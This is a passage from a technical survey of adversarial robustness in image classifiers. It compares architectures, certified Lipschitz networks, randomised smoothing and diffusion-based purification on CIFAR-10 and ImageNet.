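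The constants describe WideResNets trained with one version of one loss, and other algorithms and architectures would have different constants. A new design that lowered A would reach the same ceiling sooner, and one that lowered E′ would raise the ceiling, but these experiments can't show whether any design would do either. Debenedetti and colleagues published a smaller study at about the same time, but Bartoldson and colleagues point out that its predictions don't account for image quality. The CIFAR-10 record has stood since 2024, so nobody seems to have tested the curve beyond that point.

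### Adversarial training at scale on ImageNet

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports a billion-parameter ImageNet model with 71.0% robust accuracy, more than eleven points above the best network on RobustBench. The lead most likely comes from scale. The model trained on about a billion images, compared with about 1.3 million in the standard ImageNet training set, and is several times larger than the Swin-L at the top of the leaderboard. RobustBench ranks only the models in its own collection, and its leading ImageNet entry dates from 2023, so higher results can exist elsewhere. An adaptive attack might lower the 71.0% by a few points, as it did for some leaderboard entries, but most of the lead would remain.

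The ImageNet result is consistent with the predicted plateau only in that 71% is less than 90%. The plateau was predicted for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes instead of a thousand, at twice the budget, and there is no reason for ImageNet to have the same ceiling. The best ordinary ImageNet model classifies only 91.0% of unaltered images correctly, so robust accuracy could hardly go much higher than that, but the smaller budget also weakens the attack. The result does suggest that scale still brought large gains on ImageNet in 2024, when the CIFAR-10 curve was already flattening. Because the training data and the network grew together, their contributions can't be separated without a set of runs like those on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues name vision transformers on ImageNet as a setting in which to repeat those runs.

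## Architectures compared under the same adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues call for improved architectures but kept WideResNet, a 2016 design, for their own scaling runs because most work on this problem uses it.

Their proposal doesn't specify how much would have to change. A modest version would keep the usual components and choose or arrange them better. Borji (2022) calls for "significantly different, or entirely new, classes of models" in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* Borji argues that existing architectures all use the same building blocks, and that adversarial vulnerability may have no solution within them. Convolutional networks rely heavily on texture, partly because far more pixels belong to textures than to the outlines of objects. People rely more on shape, which small perturbations leave almost intact. Borji suggests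 that the most important missing component may be feedback, the connections through which later stages of the visual cortex influence earlier ones.

Borji's essay reports no experiments. Its main evidence is that human vision is both accurate and robust, which shows that some system can combine the two. But a brain differs from an image classifier in experience and tasks as well as wiring, so the example doesn't show that the classifier falls short because of its architecture.

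The modest version is easier to test. Researchers can train two networks in the same way, with one component changed, and compare them.

### Changing one component at a time

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, made four changes, one after another, to a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with about 26 million parameters. They trained every version on ImageNet with the same fast form of adversarial training. The number of parameters hardly changed. The table gives robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255.

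| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Within-model gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 56.05 | 30.59 | 25.46 |
| + new depths and widths | 57.85 | 33.87 | 23.98 |
| + convolutional stem | 58.00 | 34.90 | 23.10 |
| + squeeze-and-excitation | 60.22 | 36.43 | 23.79 |
| + smooth activation | 62.02 | 39.65 | 22.37 |

They trained each version three times. The standard deviation of the robust accuracies was at most about 0.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the four gains.

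A ResNet processes an image in stages. A stage's depth is its number of blocks, and its width is its number of channels, the feature maps its layers compute. Peng and colleagues averaged the ratio of width to depth over every stage except the last. For the ResNet-50 this is (64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6)/3, or 32. Among randomly sampled networks, the most robust had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. The revised network is deeper and narrower than the original, with 36, 72 and 140 channels in stages of 5, 8 and 13 blocks, which gives a ratio of 9.

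The stem is the first part of the network, which shrinks the image. Vision transformers usually cut the image into separate patches, while a convolutional stem processes overlapping windows. Peng and colleagues tested whether the overlap mattered by keeping the patches at 4 by 4 pixels and shortening the step between them. Robust accuracy rose from 31.68% with no overlap to 32.41%, 32.83% and 33.20% as the overlap increased.

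A squeeze-and-excitation block rescales each channel according to what the other channels contain. An earlier study on CIFAR-10 found that the block reduced robustness. Peng and colleagues, who compressed the channel information by a factor of 4, suspect that the earlier study's factor of 16 was too high. That can't be the whole explanation, because in their own tests on WideResNets the block did worse than no block only at factors above 32.

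The last change replaced the ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth function called SiLU. On its own, this raised the original network's robust accuracy to 34.07%. Activations with learnable parameters did no better than SiLU. (Every version used batch normalisation, so these experiments do not measure the effect of normalisation.)

The gains held up under a stronger test and training that took more compute. With standard adversarial training, the original ResNet-50 scored 63.87% clean and 34.96% under AutoAttack, and the revised one scored 70.17% and 44.14%. An unrevised network with nearly five times as many parameters scored 69.30% and 42.00%, so on ImageNet the revision raised accuracy more than the extra size did. The revision narrowed the gap between clean and robust accuracy by only about three points, because clean accuracy rose too.

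### Components, data and size on CIFAR-10

Peng and colleagues also applied their rules to WideResNets on CIFAR-10. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for the ordinary and revised versions, which were trained the same way.

| Network | Training | Ordinary (%) | Revised (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | plain, no extra images | 48.45 | 51.96 | 3.51 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES, no extra images | 51.79 | 52.10 | 0.31 |
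| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million synthetic images | 61.66 | 65.11 | 3.45 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | plain, no extra images | 50.19 | 52.13 | 1.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million synthetic images | 65.02 | 66.33 | 1.31 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic images | 70.69 | 71.07 | 0.38 |

The best result for the modest version is in the third row. With a million synthetic images, the revised WideResNet-28-10 slightly outperformed the ordinary WideResNet-70-16, which has seven times as many parameters. But the gains vary a lot. Without extra images, the smaller network gained 3.5 points under plain adversarial training and only 0.3 under TRADES.

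For the larger network, the gain shrank as the training data grew. The last row is the revision that set the 2023 record, and its gain of 0.38 points equals 38 of the 10,000 test images. Better components may mainly help a network learn more from limited data, in which case they would matter less with more data. But three rows are weak evidence, and a network that already scores 70% may be harder to improve.

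More data and compute brought much larger gains. Training the ordinary WideResNet-70-16 on 50 million synthetic images instead of 1 million, with a schedule that used more compute, raised its robust accuracy by 5.67 points, about fifteen times as much as the architectural revision then added. Bartoldson and colleagues gained a further 3.02 points with a larger WideResNet and still more images.

Architecture may also have contributed to their results. All their networks use SiLU, and their efficient WideResNet-82-8 is deeper and narrower than the 2023 WideResNet-70-16, which it beat by 0.9 points. Its width-to-depth ratio is about 15, close to the range that Peng and colleagues recommend, compared with about 35 for the older network. But it was also trained on more images, so the gain can't be attributed to architecture or data alone.

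### Stems and training recipes on ImageNet

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) measured the effects of architecture and training separately. It compared three networks with 22 to 29 million parameters: ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network; ViT-S, a vision transformer; and an intermediate design that cuts images into patches like a transformer but processes them with convolutions. Each had either its original patch stem or a convolutional one.

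The basic recipe was 50 epochs of adversarial training from random weights. The full recipe started from a network pretrained on clean images, used much heavier data augmentation, and ran for 300 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Basic recipe, patch stem (%) | Basic recipe, convolutional stem (%) | Full recipe, patch stem (%) | Full recipe, convolutional stem (%) |
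|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1 | 37.6 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Intermediate | 31.7 | 33.5 | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| ViT-S | 31.8 | 34.4 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

The full recipe added 11 to 14 points to every network, while the convolutional stem added between 0.5 and 4.1. The comparison of stems under the full recipe is slightly biased towards the convolutional ones, because no pre-trained networks with that stem existed and Singh and colleagues gave those models 100 extra epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training. The comparison under the basic recipe does not have this bias, and the convolutional stem was ahead there too.

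The stem made a bigger difference against attacks that the networks had not trained on. Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 2, the fully trained ConvNeXt-T scored 38.0% with the patch stem and 48.4% with the convolutional one. Singh and colleagues leave the reason open.

The same architecture can have very different robust accuracy depending on the training recipe. One survey of earlier models lists a robust accuracy of 43.0% for one group's ViT-B and 53.5% for another's. Comparing the first with a well-trained convolutional network would have made transformers look far less robust.

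### Convolutional networks and transformers

*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, explains that early claims that transformers were more robust often came from comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. Size and pre-training could have produced the difference.

Some early tests also used very weak attacks on networks without adversarial training. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) used ℓ∞ budgets from 0.001 to 0.01, which is from about a quarter of one brightness step to less than three steps. At 0.01, every model's robust accuracy was about zero. The networks that best withstand these attacks without adversarial training may not be the most robust after it.

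In 2021 Bai and colleagues made a fairer comparison between a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), the difference in adversarial robustness disappeared once the ResNet-50 used the transformer's optimiser and image augmentation. The transformer still did better on naturally distorted or unusual images. When Singh and colleagues tested the two adversarially trained models with AutoAttack, the ResNet-50 scored 35.5% and the transformer 36.6%.

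Against the ℓ2 attack, which neither had trained on, the ResNet scored 18.2% and the attention-based model 41.4%. The ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem reached 48.4% on the same test without using attention, so the age of the ResNet's design explains the difference at least as well as attention does.

Larger networks also reach nearly equal robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks when their training is matched. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B and a ViT-B for 250 epochs, both with convolutional stems, and the networks scored 56.1% and 54.7%. Another group trained a ConvNeXt-B and a Swin-B transformer for 300 epochs, and these scored 55.8% and 56.2%. The differences are about as large as the 1.2 points that Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B gained, without retraining, when they enlarged the test images from 224 to 256 pixels a side. Their ViT-B did better against ℓ2 attacks, scoring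 56.3% to the ConvNeXt-B's 49.1%, and Singh and colleagues concluded that neither family was a clear winner.

Later surveys differ on which family is ahead. In the ImageNet ranking of *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for robust training, the top five adversarially trained models are all vision transformers. The ranking includes models that other groups trained with their own recipes, so it does not isolate the effect of architecture.

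*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) found that a convolutional network was best on every one of the six small datasets it used. It compared 40 pre-trained networks with 5 to 90 million parameters, each fine-tuned by adversarial training. Combining the networks and datasets with two losses and three fine-tuning methods gave 1,440 training configurations. The tests used clean images, three types of attack, and common distortions such as blur. The best network overall, a ConvNeXt, averaged 66% across all datasets and tests, and networks that mix convolution and attention came second and third with about 63%. Among the smallest networks, the mixed designs did best.

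Fine-tuning length mattered far more than architecture family. When the researchers fine-tuned for 5 epochs instead of 50, the best average fell to about 41%. They also tuned each network within a fixed compute budget, so slower-training networks got fewer attempts at finding good settings. Their results apply to fine-tuning on small datasets, and they note that attention may do better at larger scales. The Swin-L transformer that leads RobustBench's ImageNet track is larger than any network in their study.

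Even if convolutional networks and transformers are about equally robust, they fail in different ways. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, and PGD reduced the accuracy of both kinds to 0%. They then blurred the attacked images to remove fine detail. At the best level of blur, the convolutional networks recovered to about 40% accuracy, because much of the attack had been in the fine detail. The transformers were also vulnerable to changes in coarser patterns. Replacing convolution with attention therefore changed which patterns an attacker could use but did not remove the vulnerability.

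The attacks used to test transformers can also give misleading results. Mondal and Jagtap describe work in which adversarial training made values inside the attention blocks so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which caused gradient masking.

### Automated search

Architecture search uses a program to choose a network's design. *HERCULES* (2026) describes several methods that search for robust networks. RobNet trains one large network containing many smaller ones, briefly fine-tunes the candidates with adversarial training, and measures their accuracy under attack. RACL favours designs with a low estimated Lipschitz constant, and WsrNAS searches for networks that are robust at several attack strengths. A public benchmark lists the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks from one standard search space, so researchers can compare search methods without retraining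 every candidate.

These searches can cover an enormous number of networks. Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025), in *ProARD*, built a ResNet with five stages, each of which can have two, three or four blocks. Every block has three possible widths and three possible expansion factors, which set the size of its middle layer. The number of combinations is

(9² + 9³ + 9⁴)⁵ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹

All of these networks share weights, so they don't need separate training, but sharing can also make them perform worse. When Mousavi and colleagues trained randomly chosen sub-networks at each step, even the most accurate was about 13% worse than an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-50. Training the large sub-networks first and the small ones later improved accuracy by 13% and robustness by 14%, about as much as random sampling had lost. The method is useful for producing small robust networks with little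 compute, but it does not show that the search found a better kind of design.

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, object to two common features of robust architecture search. Many searches arrange a fixed set of operations inside a repeated cell, which leaves little room for new layouts. Many also use adversarial training throughout, which makes it hard to separate the architecture's contribution from that of the training. Their search evolves convolutional networks with freer connections and trains every candidate without adversarial training. It scores the candidates on clean accuracy and on accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack.

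The scoring rule measured robustness only on images that a network already classified correctly, so a network that gave almost every image the same label could look very robust. Valentim and colleagues had to add a check that penalised such networks.

After longer ordinary training, the best evolved network reached 93% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47% under FGSM. The researchers interpret this as robustness that comes from the architecture itself. But they chose FGSM, a one-step attack, because they expected stronger attacks to reduce nearly every candidate's accuracy to zero, so the 47% is weak evidence of real robustness. With adversarial training, the network scored about 40% under AutoAttack at the usual budget, compared with 44% for the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues and 48% for the plainly trained WideResNet-28-10 in the table above. Selecting networks for resistance to a weak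 attack after ordinary training evidently did not find the ones that benefit most from adversarial training.

### State-space models and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Researchers have also begun to test designs newer than the vision transformer, such as state-space models. A state-space model processes image patches in sequence and updates a running summary at each one, whereas attention compares the patches directly. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) tested VMamba, a state-space model, on ImageNet without adversarial training. The largest version scored about 34% under PGD, 12 points more than a Swin transformer of similar size. Networks trained without adversarial training score close to zero at the benchmark budgets, so this attack was evidently much weaker than the benchmark attacks.

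*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) also found that, without adversarial training, the smaller state-space models were more robust than matching Swin transformers, but the larger ones were not. It then compared state-space models and transformers fine-tuned with TRADES at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on a small subset of ImageNet. Vision transformers did better than the state-space models on the dataset with far fewer patches per image, presumably CIFAR-10.

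Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) depart further from the usual components. An ordinary network learns the weights on its connections and applies the same fixed activation function everywhere, whereas a KAN learns a separate curve for each connection and adds up the results. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, August 2026) reviewed earlier tests and found no consistent pattern. One KAN lost accuracy under attack faster than an ordinary network on handwritten digits, but convolutional KANs were generally more robust than convolutional networks of similar size in a study that included CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

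In another of the studies they describe, an ordinary network did best under one-step FGSM but was among the worst under PGD, where two KAN variants did best. Such a reversal could be a sign of gradient masking. Meymani and Razavi-Far compare three KAN designs for images under several defences, including adversarial training. They don't include conventional networks trained the same way, so their benchmark isn't designed to show whether KANs would narrow the gap.

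### Why searches cannot rule out a new kind of network

Borji calls architecture search biased because it looks only at combinations of existing building blocks. For example, the 2 × 10¹⁹ networks in the search by Mousavi and colleagues are all ResNets that differ in three settings, and none has a feedback connection or any operation that a standard ResNet lacks. If they all had the same gap between clean and robust accuracy, that would be strong evidence about ResNets but almost none about designs outside the search. The search by Valentim and colleagues is freer, but it still builds its networks from convolution, pooling, normalisation and standard activations.

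The comparison between convolutional networks and transformers is more informative because attention was a substantial change. With equal training, it shifted robust accuracy under ℓ∞ by only a point or two, which is some evidence against expecting a large gain from the next new component. Borji counts transformers as convolution-based because they use a convolution to turn patches into vectors. That is a weak reason to set the result aside, since this step is a single linear operation on each patch and everything after it works differently from a convolutional network.

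Still, similar scores from two families do not establish a limit for all networks. The strong version of the proposal is hard to support or refute until someone specifies the new kind of network, because there is nothing to train. After that, a fairly simple test on CIFAR-10 would be to train the new network on the same 50 million synthetic images as the ordinary WideResNet-70-16, with the same compute, and check whether its robust accuracy under attacks tailored to its design exceeds the WideResNet's 70.69%.

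## Networks designed to be robust

Several groups have built networks that should resist attack by design, with or without adversarial training. Lipschitz-limited networks and randomised smoothing come with a proof of robustness for individual images. Designs that clean the image with a diffusion model, or that combine several views of it, have no such proof, and their reported robustness fell sharply once researchers wrote attacks specifically for them.

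### A guaranteed radius from a score margin

A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the class that scores highest. Suppose it scores a picture 0.50 for "cat" and 0.16 for "dog", the runner-up, and that its Lipschitz constant is 1. If the image changes by an ℓ2 length of r, the list of scores then changes by a length of at most r. The quickest way to close the margin of 0.34 is to lower the cat score and raise the dog score by r/√2 each, which shrinks the margin by √2 × r. The answer therefore stays "cat" after any change shorter than 0.34/√2, or about 0.24. For a Lipschitz constant L, the general rule is

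guaranteed radius = margin / (√2 × L)

One run of the network is enough to compute this radius. A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness, because the scores may also change very fast. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two networks and one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

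The rule guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a network can be provably stable on an image it misclassifies. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and whose guaranteed radius is at least as large as the perturbation budget.

A useful value for L is hard to find. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a safe upper limit, but it is usually far too high. Suppose one layer doubles a number x and halves a number y, and the next layer halves x and doubles y. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. With sixteen such pairs the product exceeds 4 billion, and the guaranteed radius shrinks by the same factor.

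Designers avoid this by using orthogonal matrices as weights. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a list of numbers without changing its length, so each such layer has a constant of exactly 1, and the product of these constants is also 1. Some methods add a penalty that pulls the weights towards orthogonality, which limits the constant only approximately. Others pass freely learned weights through a formula whose result is always orthogonal, or use an optimiser that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

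Standard attention does not fit this scheme because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so there is no limit on how fast its output can change as the input changes. Researchers have proposed substitutes with a Lipschitz limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### The best certified results

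*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) set new records for Lipschitz-limited networks with a network that uses neither attention nor convolution. Hu et al. proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances between images only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and combines the channels with orthogonal matrices. An activation that takes the absolute value of some channels makes the network non-linear.

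The table compares it with BRONet, the strongest design of 2025 in their comparison. The certified accuracies are for an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (about 0.14).

| Dataset and network | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 8.9 |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | 11.6 |
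| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 15.8 |

LipNeXt gained more clean accuracy than certified accuracy, so the difference between the two grew on both datasets. The certified gain on ImageNet is only half a point, with more than twenty times as many parameters. (BRONet had the help of synthetic images there, and LipNeXt did not. Without them BRONet's certified accuracy was 37.6%.)

Certified accuracy falls quickly as the perturbation budget grows. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's certified accuracy drops from 68.6% at a budget of 0.28 to 55.8% at 0.42. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for a budget of 1 on ImageNet. It reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier design.

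These certificates assume exact arithmetic and correct code. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the program that issues certificates for an earlier Lipschitz-limited design. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on more than 1.58% of the test images, so some certificates were wrong. A common method of estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic to save computation, and Brau and colleagues see this as another reason to check the whole calculation.

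### Why Lipschitz-limited networks could be as accurate as others

A Lipschitz limit does not by itself reduce clean accuracy. Dividing all the scores of an ordinary network by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same predictions, so its accuracy is unchanged. However, its margins are tiny, so it has almost no certified robustness.

For useful certificates, the scores should change as fast as the Lipschitz limit allows between the decision boundary and the images. With two classes, the ideal score is the distance to the boundary, positive on the cat side and negative on the dog side. Moving an image by r changes this distance by at most r, so the Lipschitz constant is 1, and the guaranteed radius exactly equals the distance to the nearest adversarial example. When the classes are well separated, a boundary halfway between them gives perfect accuracy and a wide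 guaranteed radius for every image.

Real networks can come arbitrarily close to such a score. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues about residual networks, whose layers add their result to their input. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 and ordinary ReLU activations, these networks can approximate any function with that constant on a bounded region. The proof covers functions with a single output, and nobody has shown whether it extends to many-class classifiers, which have several.

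The proof does not limit how large the network must be, and it does not show that training would find the right weights from a limited set of images. Both problems appear in the experiments. A LipNeXt with 256 million parameters reached 85.0% clean and 73.2% certified accuracy when trained only on CIFAR-10's own training images, and 88.2% and 79.2% when synthetic images were added. When Hu and colleagues trained an even larger network without the synthetic images, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell, much like the robust overfitting in adversarial training. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy.

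A network's size also affects its accuracy. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it four times as deep, from 32 layers to 128, added less than two points to clean accuracy and less than one to certified accuracy.

Training also involves a trade-off between correct answers and wide margins. Raising the temperature, a setting in a common loss, increases certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy by more. The trade-off also appears between designs. On CIFAR-10, BRONet trained without synthetic images has 81.6% clean accuracy and 42.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42. AOL, a design from 2022, has ten points less clean accuracy, at 71.6%, but 49.0% certified accuracy at the same radius.

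On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's clean accuracy is now within a percentage point of the 93.68% reached by the most robust adversarially trained network, although that network faces a much stronger attacker. On ImageNet, the restriction still lowers clean accuracy considerably. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of clean images correctly, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Peng and colleagues reached 63.87% with 26 million parameters. Theory shows that this loss is unnecessary in the two-class case, so the more likely causes are the limited set of layers, too little data and the difficulty of training.

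### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier of any architecture. It makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common class.

Suppose that the classifier would label a share p of all possible noisy copies of an image "cat". An attacker who shifts the image also shifts all of its noisy copies. For a given p, the share labeled "cat" falls the most if the region that the classifier calls "cat" has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. In this worst case, only the noise along the direction of the shift matters, and it follows a one-dimensional bell curve.

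Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. If a share p of the copies falls on the cat side, the wall must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the image. "Cat" keeps a majority until the shift reaches the wall, so

guaranteed radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. After a shift of 0.5, "cat" would still have at least 61% of the votes, and after a shift of 0.64 it could fall to exactly half.

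Brau and colleagues derive the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. For any classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In the example it starts at 1.28, so it cannot reach zero, an even vote, in less than a distance of 1.28σ. Smoothing therefore gives the voting system a known limit on how fast it can change, even if the network inside has none.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a conservative lower bound. Hu and colleagues point out that this takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, and that most researchers have therefore tested at most 1,000 images. They also object that the guarantee is only probabilistic. Researchers usually keep the chance of a false certificate below 0.1%. At that confidence level, even 10,000 unanimous votes show only that p is at least about 0.9993,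 which limits the radius to 1.6 when σ is 0.5. Ten times as many votes would raise the limit to about 1.9.

The noise lowers clean accuracy because it hides the fine detail that separates similar classes. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, which is more than forty times the guaranteed radius of 0.64. Reducing σ to 0.25 preserves more detail, but guaranteeing the same radius then requires 99.5% of the votes instead of 90%. Some versions improve their results by removing the noise from each copy with a diffusion model before classifying it.

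### Comparing certified and attack-based figures

Smoothing and Lipschitz-limited networks currently give the best certified results for ℓ2 budgets, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). It is tempting to compare those results with the leaderboard for adversarially trained networks, but a certificate and an attack put limits on opposite sides of the true value:

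certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 55.8% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.42, and the RobustBench leader scores 84.97% under attack at 0.5. Part of this 29-point difference may be a real difference in robustness. Another part may come from images that LipNeXt classifies correctly under every permitted change, but with too small a margin to prove it. The rest may come from images on which the leader would fail against an attack that nobody has tried. The two scores alone are not enough to determine how large each part is.

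A network can also be robust without being certifiable. An adversarially trained network might withstand every possible attack on an image even if the best computable bound on its Lipschitz constant gives a certified radius close to zero. Its certified accuracy would then be a poor measure of its robustness.

The budgets also differ, so LipNeXt's 81.7% is not directly comparable to the 73.71% record under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about twelve times the radius LipNeXt's certificate covers. The smoothed classifier in the example could not certify a radius of 1.74 even if all 10,000 votes agreed.

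A fair comparison would report each network's certified accuracy and its accuracy under strong attack, all at the same perturbation budget. A network's true robust accuracy lies between these two values, so one network is provably more robust than another if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack.

### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Diffusion-based purification adds noise to the incoming image, uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into a natural-looking image, and passes that image to an ordinary classifier. The noise should mask the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model should not restore them because it was trained on natural images. The classifier needs no adversarial training.

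*DiffAttack* (2023) found on CIFAR-10 that adding more noise lowers clean accuracy, because the model reconstructs the picture less accurately. Adding less noise requires fewer denoising steps, which makes it easier for an attacker to compute gradients. A moderate amount of noise gave the highest robust accuracy.

Purification is hard to test properly because the diffusion model may run dozens of times for each image, and storing everything needed for the exact gradient takes a lot of memory. Early attacks therefore used approximations. *ADBM* (2024) argued that earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure, a leading purification method, were insufficient. Its attack uses the full gradient, recomputes intermediate results to save memory, and averages over many draws of the noise.

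*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested whether purification removes the attacker's changes to the input by letting the attacker know the random draws in advance. The results suggested that the defence had worked mainly because its randomness kept changing which directions of attack would succeed. It had little ability to remove the changes.

Randomness also makes a single test misleading. Suppose an altered image fools the system on 10% of the random draws. If the evaluator submits it once, the defence has a 90% chance of being counted as robust on that image. But an attacker who can submit it twenty times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that one-time tests underestimate this risk. They also found that the usual attack, which averages the gradient over all draws of the noise,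 can end up with a direction that works on none of them. Their own attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws.

The most severe re-evaluation appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reject purification's central assumption, that a diffusion model moves an attacked image back towards natural ones. They prove that gradient-based attacks effectively target the diffusion model, itself a neural network, and make it produce images that the classifier gets wrong. They attribute purification's earlier success to inaccurate gradients and to testing only one random purification per image. *DiffBreak* reports that the defence "collapses" when both problems are corrected.

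A majority vote over many purifications should help if each one fails only occasionally, since the attacker must then make more than half of them fail. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) lists majority-vote purification among the defences that Kassis and colleagues broke.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes instead of pixel-level ones. Such changes resemble natural variation, so a denoiser tends to leave them in place. When *TARO* (2026) ran this attack on CIFAR-10, two standard purifiers fell to 0.0% accuracy. The attack limits how different the image looks, not its ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance from the original, so these results can't be compared with leaderboard scores. TARO's own purifier held up much better, but it is new, and the earlier purifiers also looked strong until other researchers attacked them.

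A diffusion model can also be the classifier. A model that takes a class label as an extra input predicts the noise in an image best, on average, when the label is right. The classifier adds noise to the image, tries each label and picks the one with the smallest prediction error, averaged over many draws of noise. In effect, it picks the class under which the whole image is most probable, whereas an ordinary classifier can rely on any pattern that separates the classes. With 100 classes and 100 draws each, classifying a single CIFAR-100 image takes 10,000 runs of the model. An exact attack needs gradients through all of them, so weak tests could overstate this design's robustness, as they did for purification.

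### Mixing an ordinary and a robust classifier

MixedNUTS combines two existing classifiers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, rather than looking for a single network that is both accurate and robust. It transforms the classifiers' scores, converts them into probabilities and takes a weighted average. The transformation exploits robust classifiers' tendency to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack.

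A mixture with a weight of 0.6 on the robust classifier and 0.4 on the ordinary one can classify both clean and attacked pictures correctly. On a clean cat picture, the robust classifier gives "dog" 0.45 and "cat" 0.40, while the ordinary one gives "cat" 0.99. The mixture gives "cat" 0.64 and "dog" 0.27, so the ordinary classifier corrects the mistake. On an attacked cat picture, the ordinary classifier gives "dog" a probability of 1. If the robust classifier gives "cat" 0.80 and "dog" 0.10, the mixture still gives "cat" the higher probability, by 0.48 to 0.46. With these weights, even when the ordinary classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 1, the mixture is correct if the robust classifier's probability for the right class is higher than for the wrong one by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

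The method greatly reduces the loss of clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ track with that of the best ordinary model. The smallest gap was 4.27 points, for a hybrid with 95.23% clean accuracy that VanillaBench lists as MixedNUTS. On CIFAR-100, its leaderboard scores also show a large gain in clean accuracy with a small loss of robustness.

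MixedNUTS shows that combining an ordinary classifier with a robust one can recover much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training, with little loss of robustness and no new architecture for either network. On attacked images, however, the mixture depends on the robust classifier. If the attacker fools the ordinary classifier completely, the mixture can be right only where the robust classifier is right by a wide enough margin. Raising the mixture's robust accuracy much would therefore still require better robust classifiers.

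### Feedback and noise from the brain

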